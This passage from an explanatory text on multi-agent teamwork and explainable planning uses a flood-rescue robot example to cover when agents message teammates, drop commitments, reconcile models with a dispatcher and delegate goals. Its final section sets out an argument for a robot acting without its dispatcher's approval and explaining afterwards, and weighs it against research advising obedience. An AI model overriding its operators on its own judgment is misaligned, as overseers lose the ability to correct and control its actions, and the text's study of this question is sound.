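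An agent decides whether to send a message by comparing two expected values. Let B be the team's gain from ending a shared task properly, C_c its loss from sending a message, C_mt its loss when teammates act on outdated information, and τ the probability that teammates don't already know the task has ended.

value of sending = B − C_c

value of silence = B − τ × C_mt

An agent should therefore send the message if τ × C_mt > C_c.

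The numbers below are invented, and losses are in minutes of robot time. A normal message takes one minute of the team's time. If S receives no message, it waits until minute 53 instead of searching nearby houses.

| Situation | τ | C_mt | τ × C_mt | C_c | Send? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R turns to the garage and S has no way of knowing | 0.95 | 53 | 50.35 | 1 | Yes |
| S has almost certainly overheard R telling the dispatcher | 0.01 | 53 | 0.53 | 1 | No |
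| R is on its way but will be half a minute late | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1 | No |
| At minute 13, R must drive 4 minutes to get a signal | 0.95 | 36 | 34.20 | 5 | Yes |

In the last row, the message would reach S at minute 17 and still save it 36 minutes. If R made the same four-minute drive at minute 0, when it has only about two minutes to spare, the person could die. No saving of S's time could justify that risk, so R should stay silent until the person is safe, even though it still owes S a message.

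Sometimes the agent isn't sure that anything has changed. STEAM adds δ, the probability that an event really ends the shared task, and C_n, the nuisance of a false alarm:

δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

Suppose the bridge is open and R detects a faint heat signal in the garage, with a 30% chance that it is a person. A rescue would delay R until minute 28, and a false alarm would make S leave the door and lose 20 minutes. The left side is 0.3 × 0.95 × 28, or about 8, and the right side is 1 + 0.7 × 20, or 15, so R shouldn't cancel the appointment yet. For this situation, STEAM has a separate warning that the joint task is under threat, which carries no nuisance cost. Once R's camera shows a person, δ is 1, the left side rises to 26.6 and the right side falls to 1, so R should cancel.

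Tambe compared selective teams, which used the rule, with "cautious" teams that always communicated and "reckless" teams that rarely did. The cautious teams completed the mission but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the selective ones. In the attack scenario, their simulation could no longer run in real time with more than six helicopters. A reckless team got stuck on its way to the battle position because one member withheld a necessary message. In a transport scenario, a reckless team managed with one or two messages but failed when Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point. The selective team coped with the same delay.

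The rule works well only if its inputs are accurate. STEAM used rough values (low, medium and high), and its designers supplied the costs. To estimate τ, STEAM assumed that teammates in the same place perceive the same things. R and S are in different places, so R should assume that S doesn't know.

### What a member may decide alone

Telling S about the change doesn't settle whether R was entitled to make it. SharedPlans, another theory of teamwork, addresses this more directly. In the version that Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, describe, members of a team have a shared plan when:

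- each intends that the group carry out the activity;
- they mutually believe in a way of doing it, which may be incomplete;
- there are individual or group plans for its steps;
- they intend that whoever has a step succeed in it;
- if the plan is incomplete, they intend that the group complete it.

Members may change their intentions about the group's activity only in line with a group decision. This rule doesn't cover a task the group has given to one agent, because only that agent has a decision to make. R may replace the bridge with the detour on its own, because driving to the school is R's job. But it may not reschedule the lifting of the door alone, because R and S share that task.

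With about two minutes to spare, R can't hold a vote. But Grosz and Hunsberger allow a group to delegate decisions to one member, so the team could decide before the mission that any robot that finds a casualty in immediate danger may postpone its appointments. R's turn would then follow a group decision, and R would only have to report that it had used this authority.

SharedPlans also gives R a reason to say more than "I'm not coming". S intends that R succeed in its part, and may be able to help if it knows what the problem is, for example by finding a better route. The joint persistent goal requires only that R report the status of the goal.

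Neither theory determines how readily an agent should leave a team task for something better. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002) studied this in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, using a simulation called SPIRE. Sixty agents worked on team tasks for 52 simulated weeks and sometimes received better-paid outside offers. An agent that accepted one had to default on a team task. The whole team shared the cost, which was higher if no other agent could take over the task.

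Under one of the two policies they tested, agents with better records received more valuable tasks. Each week, an agent's new score was:

new score = 0.5 × old score − d − 5 × D

Here d is the number of tasks the agent left to a replacement that week and D is the number it left undone. An agent with a clean record that leaves one task undone scores −5. A week without defaults raises this to −2.5, and another raises it to −1.25. If a replacement had taken over the task, the agent would have scored −1 instead of −5.

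Under this policy, agents earned most on average when they gave a small weight, 10%, to their own sense of being good teammates and didn't value future income too highly. Agents that defaulted more often cost the group more than they gained, while those that defaulted less often missed worthwhile offers. In mixed groups, less responsible agents gained very little by taking advantage of the others.

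The results support letting agents break commitments occasionally, though R, unlike these agents, isn't breaking its commitment for pay. SPIRE also reassigned a dropped task automatically if anyone was free. In a real team, somebody first has to know that the task needs someone else to do it, so an early message from R could determine whether anyone takes it over.

The score counts defaults regardless of the reason, so R would lose as many points for leaving to save a life as for wandering off. That flaw would matter in rescue work. The agents' private sense of being good teammates depended more on the reason, dropping less when they left a minor task for a valuable one. A rescue team that keeps such records should include the reason for each default.

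### Agreeing on the exits in advance

A team can also write into a commitment how an agent may get out of it. *I–Globe* (Komenda, Vokřínek and colleagues, 2008) did this for simulated logistics on an imaginary island. In one scenario, a disaster has injured people in three cities. Medical units hire trucks or helicopters to reach them and more trucks to bring supplies, so one failed delivery can hold up several other agents.

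They build on a definition by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge:

Commit(A, ψ, φ, λ), where λ = {(ρ₁, γ₁), …, (ρₖ, γₖ)}

Agent A commits to achieving φ once condition ψ holds. The list λ contains the exits from this commitment. For example, if ρ₁ becomes true, A may drop φ as long as it brings about γ₁. Komenda and colleagues use three main kinds of exit, which might look like this for R's appointment with S.

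| Exit | When R may use it | What R must bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | R will be late, and S accepts a later time | A new commitment to lift the door by minute 53 |
| Delegation | R can't come, and another robot can | That robot's commitment to lift the door with S |
| Full decommitment | R can't come, and neither of the other exits works | S and the dispatcher know that nobody is coming |

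The last cell, added for this case, is what Komenda and colleagues call a minimal social commitment, which requires an agent to notify its team when it can't do what it promised. This is easier to satisfy than a joint persistent goal because the agent only has to give notice, not establish mutual belief.

I-Globe coordinates agents by pairing one agent's commitment to wait with another's commitment to notify it. If only that notification could end the wait, the first agent could get stuck when the second failed to send it. To prevent this, I-Globe links the two commitments so that when the second agent drops its own, it can trigger a request that the first drop its commitment to wait.

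In another scenario, trucks break down while carrying builders to work. A broken truck drops all its commitments, so the builder it was carrying has to find another vehicle. To do that, the builder needs to know that the truck is out of service, but not which part failed.

Komenda and colleagues tested the exits by giving each agent 100 commitments and delaying its work at random. The schedule had no slack, so agents with none of the three exits kept at most two commitments. When delays doubled the workload, agents with one kind of exit kept up to 15% of their commitments, and those with two kinds kept up to 30%. Agents that tried relaxation first, then delegation and then full decommitment kept about 50%, roughly as many as they had capacity for. Under heavier loads, trying delegation first saved more commitments, but the results varied more from run to run.

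Agents that could drop a task kept more of their other promises because they had more time for them. However, all the delays were forced on the agents. No agent dropped a task it could still have finished on time in order to do something more important, so the experiment doesn't show how well these rules would handle R's choice.

### Notice, reason and consequence

A message about a change of commitment can contain three kinds of information: notice of what the agent has stopped doing ("I am not coming at minute 10"), the reason it stopped ("someone is trapped in the garage"), and the consequence, or what the others should now expect ("expect me by minute 53").

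In STEAM, a pilot that sees a tank ahead uses one short message to tell its company that the current flight plan is over, that they must evade the tank, and what the tank's position and direction are. The pilot includes the position and direction because the others need them for their next manoeuvre. Designers specify such needs in advance, so the same event can produce different messages depending on what the team will do next.

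R's two listeners have different decisions to make, and receiving only one kind of information would leave them in different positions.

| If R sends only | S | The dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Can stop waiting, but doesn't know whether to come back | Knows that R won't arrive as planned, but not for how long or whether R is faulty |
| Reason | Has to guess that R will be late, and might leave to help at the garage | Can send medical help, but has to guess what happens to the school |
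| Consequence | Can work elsewhere and return in time | Can decide whether to send another robot to the school, but can't judge R's choice |

A waiting teammate mostly needs to know how the change affects it. If R tells S that it will arrive by minute 53, S can infer that R won't be there at minute 10, so R doesn't need to say so separately. This is enough only because R has deferred the search. If R had abandoned it, R would need to tell S explicitly and say whether anyone else was coming.

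S usually doesn't need the reason unless it affects S's own plans. S needs to know about the person in the garage if S could help free them, and about the collapsed bridge if S plans to leave the school that way.

The dispatcher needs to know that no searcher is on the way to the school, how long that will last, and why R dropped the goal. The reason matters because the person may need an ambulance, other robots may be heading for the bridge, and the dispatcher may know something that would change R's decision.

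R could therefore send S a short message: "I can't be at the door at minute 10. Can you meet me there by minute 53?" The dispatcher would get a longer one: "I have postponed the school search. The bridge is down, and someone in the flooding garage has about 15 minutes left. I expect to reach the school by minute 53." If S accepts the new time, the two robots have a new appointment, and R owes S another message if the detour is slower than expected.

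## Correcting a dispatcher's incomplete picture of the situation

The dispatcher judges R's turn by a map that shows an open bridge and an empty garage, and on that map the turn is a mistake. R has to change what the dispatcher believes about the town, because describing its reasoning won't be enough. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) builds a method of explanation, called model reconciliation, around this idea. It argues that an agent should find the differences between its own picture of the world and the listener's, and pass on those that make its plan look sensible, rather than explain the plan purely in terms of its own picture.

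### One plan, two models

A model here consists of a starting situation, a set of goals and the available actions, with each action's conditions, effects and cost. R plans in its own model, M_R, and the dispatcher judges the plan in another, M_H. Let π* be the cheapest plan in M_R, C(π*, M) its cost in a model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M. R's plan needs explaining when it isn't the cheapest in the dispatcher's model:

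C(π*, M_H) > C*(M_H)

R has to consider danger to people as well as driving time when it compares plans. Otherwise, nothing about the garage could justify arriving late at the school.

An explanation is a set of changes that turns M_H into an updated model, M′. Each change has to agree with the agent's own model, so the agent can't justify itself with something it believes to be false. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that an agent without this restriction could deceive people. They also distinguish explanations by what each one guarantees.

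- A complete explanation makes the agent's plan the best one in the updated model, so that C(π*, M′) = C*(M′).
- A minimally complete explanation does this with the fewest possible changes.
- A monotonic explanation stays complete whatever other differences the human discovers later. A minimally monotonic one achieves this with the fewest changes.

An agent could list every difference between its picture of the situation and the dispatcher's. This explanation is always complete and monotonic, but it may take a long time to read. The agent could instead list only the differences that concern the actions in its plan. That list is quick to compute, but it may omit the differences that make another plan look better to the dispatcher.

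One example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves; tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who doesn't know this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down, and thinks the tucking is a waste of time. The minimally complete explanation is one fact, that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked. But if the person later learns that the torso must also be low, and still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, they will expect a separate crouch and the plan will look wrong again. The monotonic explanation has two facts, that moving requires a low torso and that tucking lowers it.

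### Searching for the shortest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, a program starts from the human's model and works towards the agent's.

1. It computes the best plan in the human's model. If the agent's plan is equally good there, nothing needs explaining.
2. It corrects one difference and computes the best plan again, repeating this for each difference separately.
3. If no single correction is enough, it tries pairs, then sets of three, and so on.
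4. It stops at the first updated model in which the agent's plan is the best. The corrections that led there are the explanation.

The program saves time by first trying corrections that affect actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the human expects. To find a monotonic explanation, it starts from the agent's model instead and adds the human's errors to it. It looks for the largest set of errors that can be added in any combination while the agent's plan still looks best. The agent then has to explain only the remaining differences.

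With n differences there are 2ⁿ possible models, so ten differences give 1,024. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. R has about two minutes to spare. A faster version replaces the test for the best plan with simpler checks, but it can stop too early. In two delivery problems, it gave only three facts when a complete explanation needed five.

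The reduction in length also varied by problem. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences, minimally complete explanations contained two or three facts and monotonic ones contained three to five. In the delivery problems, nearly all five differences affected the plan, so both kinds contained four or five facts.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether an agent needs to show that its plan is the best possible. Hybrid systems combine separate actions with quantities that change continuously, such as the water level in the garage, and no general procedure can find the best plan for all of them. It would be enough for R to show that its plan is better than the one the dispatcher expected.

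### Justifying the turn and updating the team

R and the dispatcher disagree about two facts, so R has only four models to compare. Suppose the shortest route from the ambulance station to the garage crosses the bridge.

| What R tells the dispatcher | Does going to the garage first look best? | When the dispatcher would expect R at the school | Likely ambulance route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Minute 10 | No ambulance sent |
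| Only that the bridge is down | No | Minute 35 | No ambulance sent |
| Only that someone is in the flooding garage | Yes | Minute 28 | Over the bridge |
| Both facts | Yes | By minute 53 | Another road |

The minimally complete explanation of R's turn is that there is a person in the garage. Once the dispatcher knows this, they can see that going there first is the best choice whether or not the bridge is standing. But this explanation, though true, leaves out the bridge's collapse, so the dispatcher reasonably sends an ambulance towards it. The dispatcher also expects R to reach the school 25 minutes earlier than it will, and may decide not to send another robot there.

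A monotonic explanation, which continues to justify R's decision whatever the dispatcher learns later, would not help. News of the bridge would not weaken the case for going to the garage, so the single fact about the person is monotonic as well as minimal, even though it omits the bridge.

If R were explaining its whole plan, it would have to mention the bridge to justify the detour. Going by the dispatcher's map, a robot that had finished at the garage would take the bridge to the school, so the detour would look like a mistake. But a dispatcher who asks why R turned is asking only about the garage, so how much R tells the dispatcher about the bridge depends on how much of its plan someone happens to question.

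*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can be tied for shortest, and that users value them differently although they are equivalent in theory. If there were two people in the garage, either one would justify the turn, so a minimal explanation would mention only one, and the dispatcher might send too few medics.

A minimal justification can therefore leave out facts the team needs. To justify its plan, R checks whether the plan looks best in the dispatcher's model. R should also check whether the plans others are likely to make would work in its own model, which can reveal the missing facts. An ambulance route over the bridge would fail this check. R may not know where the ambulances are, but it can reasonably guess that someone will want to use a main bridge.

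Sending every difference between the robot's picture and the dispatcher's isn't a good remedy either. A robot that has driven through a damaged town may have found hundreds of blocked alleys, few of which will affect anyone's decisions. The message should mention the bridge because other vehicles use it, even though it didn't affect R's decision to turn.

### Tests with people

In a second paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested these explanations in a mock search and rescue mission. A robot was inside a damaged building, and a commander outside had a map from before the disaster. Since then, rubble had blocked some passages, and others had opened up.

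In one study, 22 people played the robot, and each explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. The 12 participants who only had to show that their route was the best mostly marked every difference. The other ten were also told to use as little information as they needed, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. The researchers suggest that the first group marked so much because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

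More participants thought map corrections were necessary than thought they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the costs of different routes. Some also left out corrections that the teammate could infer by watching. If a robot drives through a corridor that the map shows as blocked, an observer can tell that the corridor is clear. The dispatcher can't infer the state of the bridge this way, because R never tries to cross it, and a turn towards the garage looks the same whether the bridge is up or down.

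In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route on their own map and had to decide whether it was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. After receiving an explanation, even a minimal one, participants chose correctly in the great majority of cases.

This result supports using minimal explanations to justify a plan, but participants didn't have to use the corrected map for anything else. A commander could get full marks while believing that a blocked corridor was open, as long as the robot's route didn't depend on it. The study didn't test whether that commander would send a second team down the corridor.

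When the robot's route was already the best on their own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners. The 2017 method assumes the human can compute the best plan as well as the agent can. A busy dispatcher may not work out the new arrival time from the news about the bridge, so R should state both.

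A robot can avoid explaining by taking the route the human expects, but that route may have a much higher cost. In the same study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an explanation of 2.5 facts. Compromise routes cost 8.5 and needed one fact, while the routes that people expected cost 16 and needed none. R can't take the route the dispatcher expects because it crosses a bridge that no longer exists.

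### When the agent doesn't know what the dispatcher believes

The method needs both the agent's model and the human's. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the agent already had the human's model, but acknowledged that in practice the agent would have to learn it. R knows what the dispatcher's map showed when the mission began, but a caller may have reported the bridge since then. If R wrongly assumes that the dispatcher has heard about the bridge, it will leave out the most important fact.

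When an agent can narrow the human's model down to a few possibilities, it can look for an explanation that works in all of them, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* calls a conformant explanation. This kind of explanation may include more than the human needs, but for R that means only a few extra words about the bridge. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) instead trains a stand-in for the user's mental model before the mission and uses it to predict what effect an explanation will have. The stand-in might learn how dispatchers usually react to a change of route, but its training couldn't include what this dispatcher heard two minutes ago.

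The agent can also learn about the human's model of the situation through dialogue. In *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022), the robot proposes a plan with an explanation, which is empty in the first proposal. The human can accept the proposal, reply that part of the explanation is redundant, say why the plan wouldn't work, or offer a better plan. The robot learns something about the human's model from each reply and adjusts its next proposal.

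R might propose going to the garage first. The dispatcher replies that R could be at the school in ten minutes. R answers that someone in the garage has about 15 minutes left, and the dispatcher agrees. The conversation ends without either of them mentioning the collapsed bridge. Ho and Tran's example ends the same way. A robot corrects two of a person's mistakes about stacking blocks, and they agree on a plan while the person still has a false belief about a third action. The robot can't detect this belief. In another task, the false belief leads the person to propose a plan that can't work, and the robot discovers the mistake only then. In the rescue, the corresponding plan could be the ambulance route, which the dispatcher might not mention to R.

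In Ho and Tran's tests, a program played the human, and the two sides reached agreement within seven rounds. Total times ranged from two seconds to more than an hour, mostly because both sides had to replan repeatedly. The method also assumes that both parties are truthful and communication is perfect, but the radio link in a damaged town may not allow even three rounds.

If R can send only one or two sentences, it has to choose them well. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, choose what to say by how much it reduces the listener's uncertainty about the robot. The robot keeps an estimate of how likely the listener thinks each possible combination of plan and belief is. The information gain of a message is, in effect:

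gain = log₂ (probability of the true combination after the message ÷ its probability before)

In an invented example, the dispatcher sees R turn and considers four explanations equally likely: R is faulty, it needs to recharge, it is taking another road to the school, or it is rescuing someone before going to the school. The dispatcher therefore gives the true explanation a probability of 1/4.

| R's message | Explanations that still fit | Gain |
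|---|---|---|
| "I'm turning left" | Four | 0 bits |
| "I will search the school" | Two | 1 bit |
| "I will free someone in the garage" | One | 2 bits |

Persiani and Hellström tested the idea with ten people, who read a warehouse robot's plan one action at a time and guessed its goal. When the robot gave the most informative actions first, people guessed correctly 85% of the time after reading a fifth of the plan (about two actions). To do as well, they needed half the plan when the robot listed its actions backwards and almost all of it when the actions were in order. R should therefore start with the rescue and leave the turn and the roads for later.

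The participants could see the whole scene, so the experiment didn't test whether the method corrects false beliefs about the surroundings. The measure scores messages higher when they help the listener understand the robot. "I will take the detour" might reveal that the robot believes the bridge is down, but the message wouldn't score any higher for sparing an ambulance a wasted trip. The robot still needs an estimate of what the listener thinks, although that estimate can now be uncertain.

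A question often reveals part of what the person asking believes. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, apply this idea to a wheelchair with a robotic arm. When a user asks why the robot can't pick up a greenish cup, a language model extracts the object and the action from the question. It then checks whether the robot's knowledge includes such objects, whether the robot currently detects one, and whether something is preventing the action. The robot gives the first mismatch as its explanation, so it doesn't need a complete model of the user.

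The user can then help the robot recover. If the robot can't see a cup, it may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If it says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer that it's closed, and the robot changes its model. In ordinary model reconciliation, though, only the human's model changes. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) gives the usual reason, that the agent is explaining from its own perspective and presumably thinks its model is correct.

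Besch and colleagues ran 40 recorded situations three times each. The system correctly explained every case of a missing object and 78.8% of the cases in which a condition for an action was unmet. It gave suitable recovery suggestions 78.1% of the time. Some errors came from the robot's internal names, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised the share of unmet conditions explained correctly from 78.8% to 92.4%. A model that saw only the camera image, without the robot's stored beliefs, did considerably worse. The system has not yet been tested in a user study.

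What the dispatcher learns from R would depend on how they word the question. "Why can't you cross the bridge?" shows that the dispatcher thinks the bridge is open, but if they asked "Why did you turn round?", R would have no sign of that belief and would have to bring up the bridge unprompted.

### Handing the goal to another agent

R could also ask another robot, T, to search the school. T would then need to know what R has seen, as the dispatcher does, but for the more practical reason that it is about to drive there. *Multi-agent Goal Delegation Using Theory of Mind* (Gogineni, Kondrakunta and Cox, 2022) describes how an agent can delegate a goal to another agent using theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know, want and intend.

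1. The agent ranks its goals by priority, estimates what each will cost in time or other resources, and finds those it can't achieve.
2. For each of these goals it identifies landmarks, which are situations that every successful plan has to pass through. It chooses the agent that can reach the first landmark most cheaply.
3. It works out how that agent would probably get there, given what it seems to know.
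4. It collects everything it knows that relates to the steps of that plan, removes what the other agent already knows, and sends the rest with its request.
5. It waits for an acknowledgement before returning to its own goals. The other agent may refuse, in which case it tries the next best candidate.

In one example, an underwater vehicle called Remus runs out of time to clear all its assigned areas of mines. It asks a glider, Grace, to clear one of them. Grace's route passes through a stretch where Remus has found unexpected mines, so Remus includes their positions in the request.

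With this procedure, R would tell T that the bridge is down, even though T hasn't asked R to justify anything. The first landmark for the school search is being at the school, and T would cross the river to get there if it followed its map. The procedure selects facts based on the listener's plan, whereas a minimal justification selects them based on the speaker's. R could use the same procedure for the dispatcher by treating each decision the dispatcher is likely to make, such as choosing an ambulance route, as a plan to check.

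R might still not mention a gas leak on an upper floor, because it checks T's plan only as far as the school. R also counts any fact that involves the same place or the same kind of relation as related, so it may send T details that T can't use.

Gogineni and colleagues compared several ways of handling goals in 100 planning problems with simulated Mars rovers, whose equipment sometimes broke. They ran each problem three times.

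| What the rovers did with goals they couldn't achieve | Goals achieved, about |
|---|---|
| Kept them | 63% |
| Gave them to a random rover | 67% |
| Held an auction | 72% |
| Chose a suitable rover, which had to accept | 73% |
| Chose a suitable rover, which could refuse | 79% |
| Also shared relevant knowledge | 90% |

Sharing knowledge added about 11 percentage points, almost twice as much as letting rovers refuse. The pattern was similar in a simulated survey of a marine reserve, where vehicles shared information about currents that had disabled them.

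The rovers also explained why they wanted the goal achieved. Gogineni and colleagues list missing reasons as a weakness of earlier systems, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of sharing other knowledge. A reason could still matter to T, because T can use it to work out when it can drop the task. The dispatcher also needs to hear that T has accepted the task, or it may send a third robot to the same school.

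### Facts that pass through several agents

R may be unable to reach the dispatcher directly and have to send its news through S or T. The message may pass through several machines before a person reads it, and R can't know who that person will be or what they will already have heard.

In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) argue that in such cases an agent shouldn't try to model the reader, because the next worker may not have been chosen yet at a handover. Their system instead reconciles two accounts of the world, an automatic log and a worker's written report. It labels each fact as confirmed by both sources, supported by only one, or disputed, and keeps both versions of disputed facts. It also removes facts that later events have made outdated, such as a patient's need for medicine that the log shows someone has since delivered.

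The researchers tested it on reports by 13 students who had spent ten minutes looking after five patients in a simulated ward. They then estimated how much searching each report would save the next worker and how much harm its errors would do, measured in the same units.

| Report | Median search cost saved | Median cost of false information |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 158.9 | 135.7 |
| Log and student's report, reconciled | 548.6 | 45.7 |

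A report generated from the log alone had a median error cost of zero, but it saved less searching because the log didn't record conversations. When the same small language model received both sources without the reconciliation step, it saved about as much searching as the full system but had an error cost of 180, repeating the students' mistakes and adding made-up facts.

Merging more sources doesn't always improve a report. The log alone did better than the reconciled report on a combined measure that weighted false information three times as heavily as missing information. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer and stronger model, did about as well without the reconciliation step as with it. The case for structure therefore now rests less on accuracy than on being able to check where each fact came from. Readers of the test reports couldn't do that, because the system kept the sources internally and left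 them out of the final text. The savings are estimates, because no second worker took over the task.

Weak evidence can look strong when the dispatcher doesn't know its source. Suppose R sees the bridge from a distance and tells S and T that it is down, and all three report this to the dispatcher, who now has three messages based on one observation. To use invented numbers, say the dispatcher thought there was a 10% chance that the bridge had collapsed, and a robot is nine times as likely to report a collapse when there has been one as when there hasn't. The odds of a collapse start at 1 to 9, and R's observation makes them even, or 50%. If the dispatcher treats the three messages as independent, the odds become 81 to 1, or almost 99%. If every message named R as the source, the dispatcher would know to count the observation once and might ask T to look at the bridge.

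Leaving out when a message was first sent causes a different kind of error. At minute 0, R tells S that someone in the garage has about 15 minutes left. S reaches the dispatcher at minute 6 and repeats the message word for word. The dispatcher now thinks the person has until about minute 21. If R then broke down, a crew that could arrive by minute 18 would seem to be in time. R should have said "until about minute 15", which remains correct however long the message takes.

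The dispatcher also has to order reports by when the observation was made, not by when the message arrived. Suppose T passes the garage at minute 14, after the rescue, and reports it empty. At minute 16, a delayed copy of R's first message arrives. A system that uses the most recently arrived message will again list the person as being in the garage and may send a crew to look for them.

Agents that relay a fact should include who first observed it, when, whether that observer saw it or inferred it, and how sure the observer was. The message "Bridge down. Seen by R, minute 0, from 200 m, fairly sure" takes about 60 bytes, well within the 256-byte limit for voice messages in the RoboCup simulation. Each agent that passes the message on can add its own observation, but it shouldn't raise the original confidence just because it has repeated the message.

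An agent's beliefs about its teammates need the same care. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) assigns a confidence level to each belief that one agent infers another holds, and treats partial agreement as the normal outcome. The delegation procedure by Gogineni and colleagues, however, marks facts as known to the other agent as soon as it selects them for sending. If the message is lost, R will believe that T knows about the bridge and won't mention it again. R should mark the fact as sent, and change that to known only when T acknowledges it or chooses a route that avoids the river.

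## When the operator disagrees with the change

Suppose R has sent its reasons and the dispatcher still thinks the turn was a mistake. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether anyone is in the garage, or about which task matters more. They have to find out which, because someone can check a fact, but a difference in priorities has to be settled by someone with the authority to do so.

### Finding where two accounts part

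*Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) describes a method for finding where two accounts of a BDI agent's behaviour differ. Each of two participants holds a trace, a step-by-step record of the agent's beliefs, perceived events, selected plans and actions. One trace is usually the agent's own, and the other is what a person thinks happened. The participants reveal their traces piece by piece until they find a difference or conclude that they agree.

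The agent runs a program in SimpleBDI, a deliberately small language. The agent repeatedly takes in new information, selects a plan and executes it. Each plan has a priority and a guard, the set of beliefs that must hold before the agent can select that plan. A plan can change the agent's beliefs, trigger an action or both. If both participants apply these rules correctly, their traces can differ only if they assume different starting beliefs, perceptions, plans or priorities.

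The dialogue opens with a question about why the agent did or didn't do something.

| After this move | The other participant may |
|---|---|
| Asking why the agent didn't do something | State that it did, or ask why it should have |
| Asking why the agent did something | State that it didn't, or name the plan behind the action |
| Naming a plan | Accept it, ask why the agent selected it, name a different plan, or state that they know of no such plan |
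| Naming a different plan in reply | Do any of these except name a third plan, or state that their own plan has priority |
| Asking why the agent selected a plan | State the beliefs that allowed it, and how long each one held |
| Stating that the agent held a belief | Accept it, ask why, or state that the agent didn't hold it |
| Stating that the agent didn't hold a belief | Accept it or ask why |
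| Asking why the agent held or lacked a belief | Cite the perception or the plan that added or removed it |

Participants may not repeat a move. Dennis and Oren prove that a participant can always reply to an open question or claim, and that every dialogue ends because the answers keep leading back to earlier moments. If each participant starts with an accurate picture of the other's trace, that picture stays accurate. They also prove that when two participants disagree about an action, some dialogue will link the disagreement to a perception, an unknown plan or a priority.

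The number of moves grows at most in proportion to g × T × k, where g is the number of beliefs in a guard, T the number of time points and k the number of plans. With 3 beliefs, 50 time points and 20 plans, that product is 3,000, far too many for a radio conversation. The basic method can also produce many digressions that seem redundant, and Dennis and Oren searched a large number of dialogues for compact examples that made sense to publish. They therefore add a strategy in which participants ask "why" only about things they disagree with.

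### A doubtful reading from the garage

Suppose R detected the person with a heat sensor and has no camera image. At minute 1, the dispatcher questions the turn.

1. The dispatcher asks why R drove towards the garage, and R names its garage-rescue plan.
2. The dispatcher asks why R selected that plan. R replies that it believed the road was clear and that there was a casualty in the garage.
3. The dispatcher accepts that the road was clear but asks why R believed there was a casualty.
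4. R names another plan, which adds the belief "casualty" whenever R believes there is a heat source the size of a person.
5. The dispatcher asks why R selected this plan, and R replies that it believed there was such a heat source.
6. The dispatcher asks why R believed that, and R cites a reading from its heat sensor at minute 0.

The dialogue ends here because a perception comes from outside the program, so R has nothing further to cite. The heat reading is in R's trace but not in the dispatcher's. The dispatcher has also learned that R never saw a person. Building records show a boiler against the wall R was facing, so the reading is now doubtful.

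The dispatcher could discover this only because R's program stores the sensor reading separately from the conclusion it drew. If the sensor software had reported "casualty" directly, R could only have cited that report, and nobody would have considered a boiler.

When one participant is the agent itself, Dennis and Oren treat its trace as correct, so they attribute any difference to a mistake in the other participant's assumptions. R's trace may well be right about what R perceived and did, but it can't establish what was in the garage. In SimpleBDI, an agent either holds a belief or doesn't, so a faint heat signal counts as much as a clear photograph. The method also doesn't specify how either side should change its beliefs afterwards. In this case, R could point its camera at the wall before it starts a rescue.

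One run of the method may reveal only one disagreement. The bridge never came up in this run, so R and the dispatcher would need another to discover that they disagree about it. Dennis and Oren tested the method with two programs, one standing in for the human, and left experiments with people for later.

In another of their examples, a person asks why a robot inspected barrels instead of a wall. The person thinks the wall has priority, while the robot's program ranks the two tasks equally. No sensor reading can settle that disagreement, and none could if the dispatcher agreed that someone was in the garage but still wanted the school searched first. The dispatcher and the agent would then have to settle whose ranking counts.

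### Acting first and explaining afterwards

The argument for R turning without approval goes as follows.

1. R knows something that the dispatcher doesn't.
2. Asking takes time.
3. Someone may die in that time.
4. R can reverse the turn if it proves to be a mistake.
5. R should therefore turn at once and explain afterwards.

Some theoretical work supports letting R use its own judgement. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that tries to work out what they want can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. The dispatcher presumably ordered the search to save lives, and would want R to save one in the garage too. But Milli and colleagues also studied how a robot's performance suffers when it is wrong about what people care about or how rational they are. They suggest that robots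 should decide intelligently when to obey, but "err on the side of obedience".

R's knowledge is also incomplete. The heat may be coming from a boiler, and the dispatcher may know that a fire crew is two minutes from the garage, or that a parent has just reported children in the school. If nobody else can reach the garage in time, going there first saves more lives on average when

p × s > d

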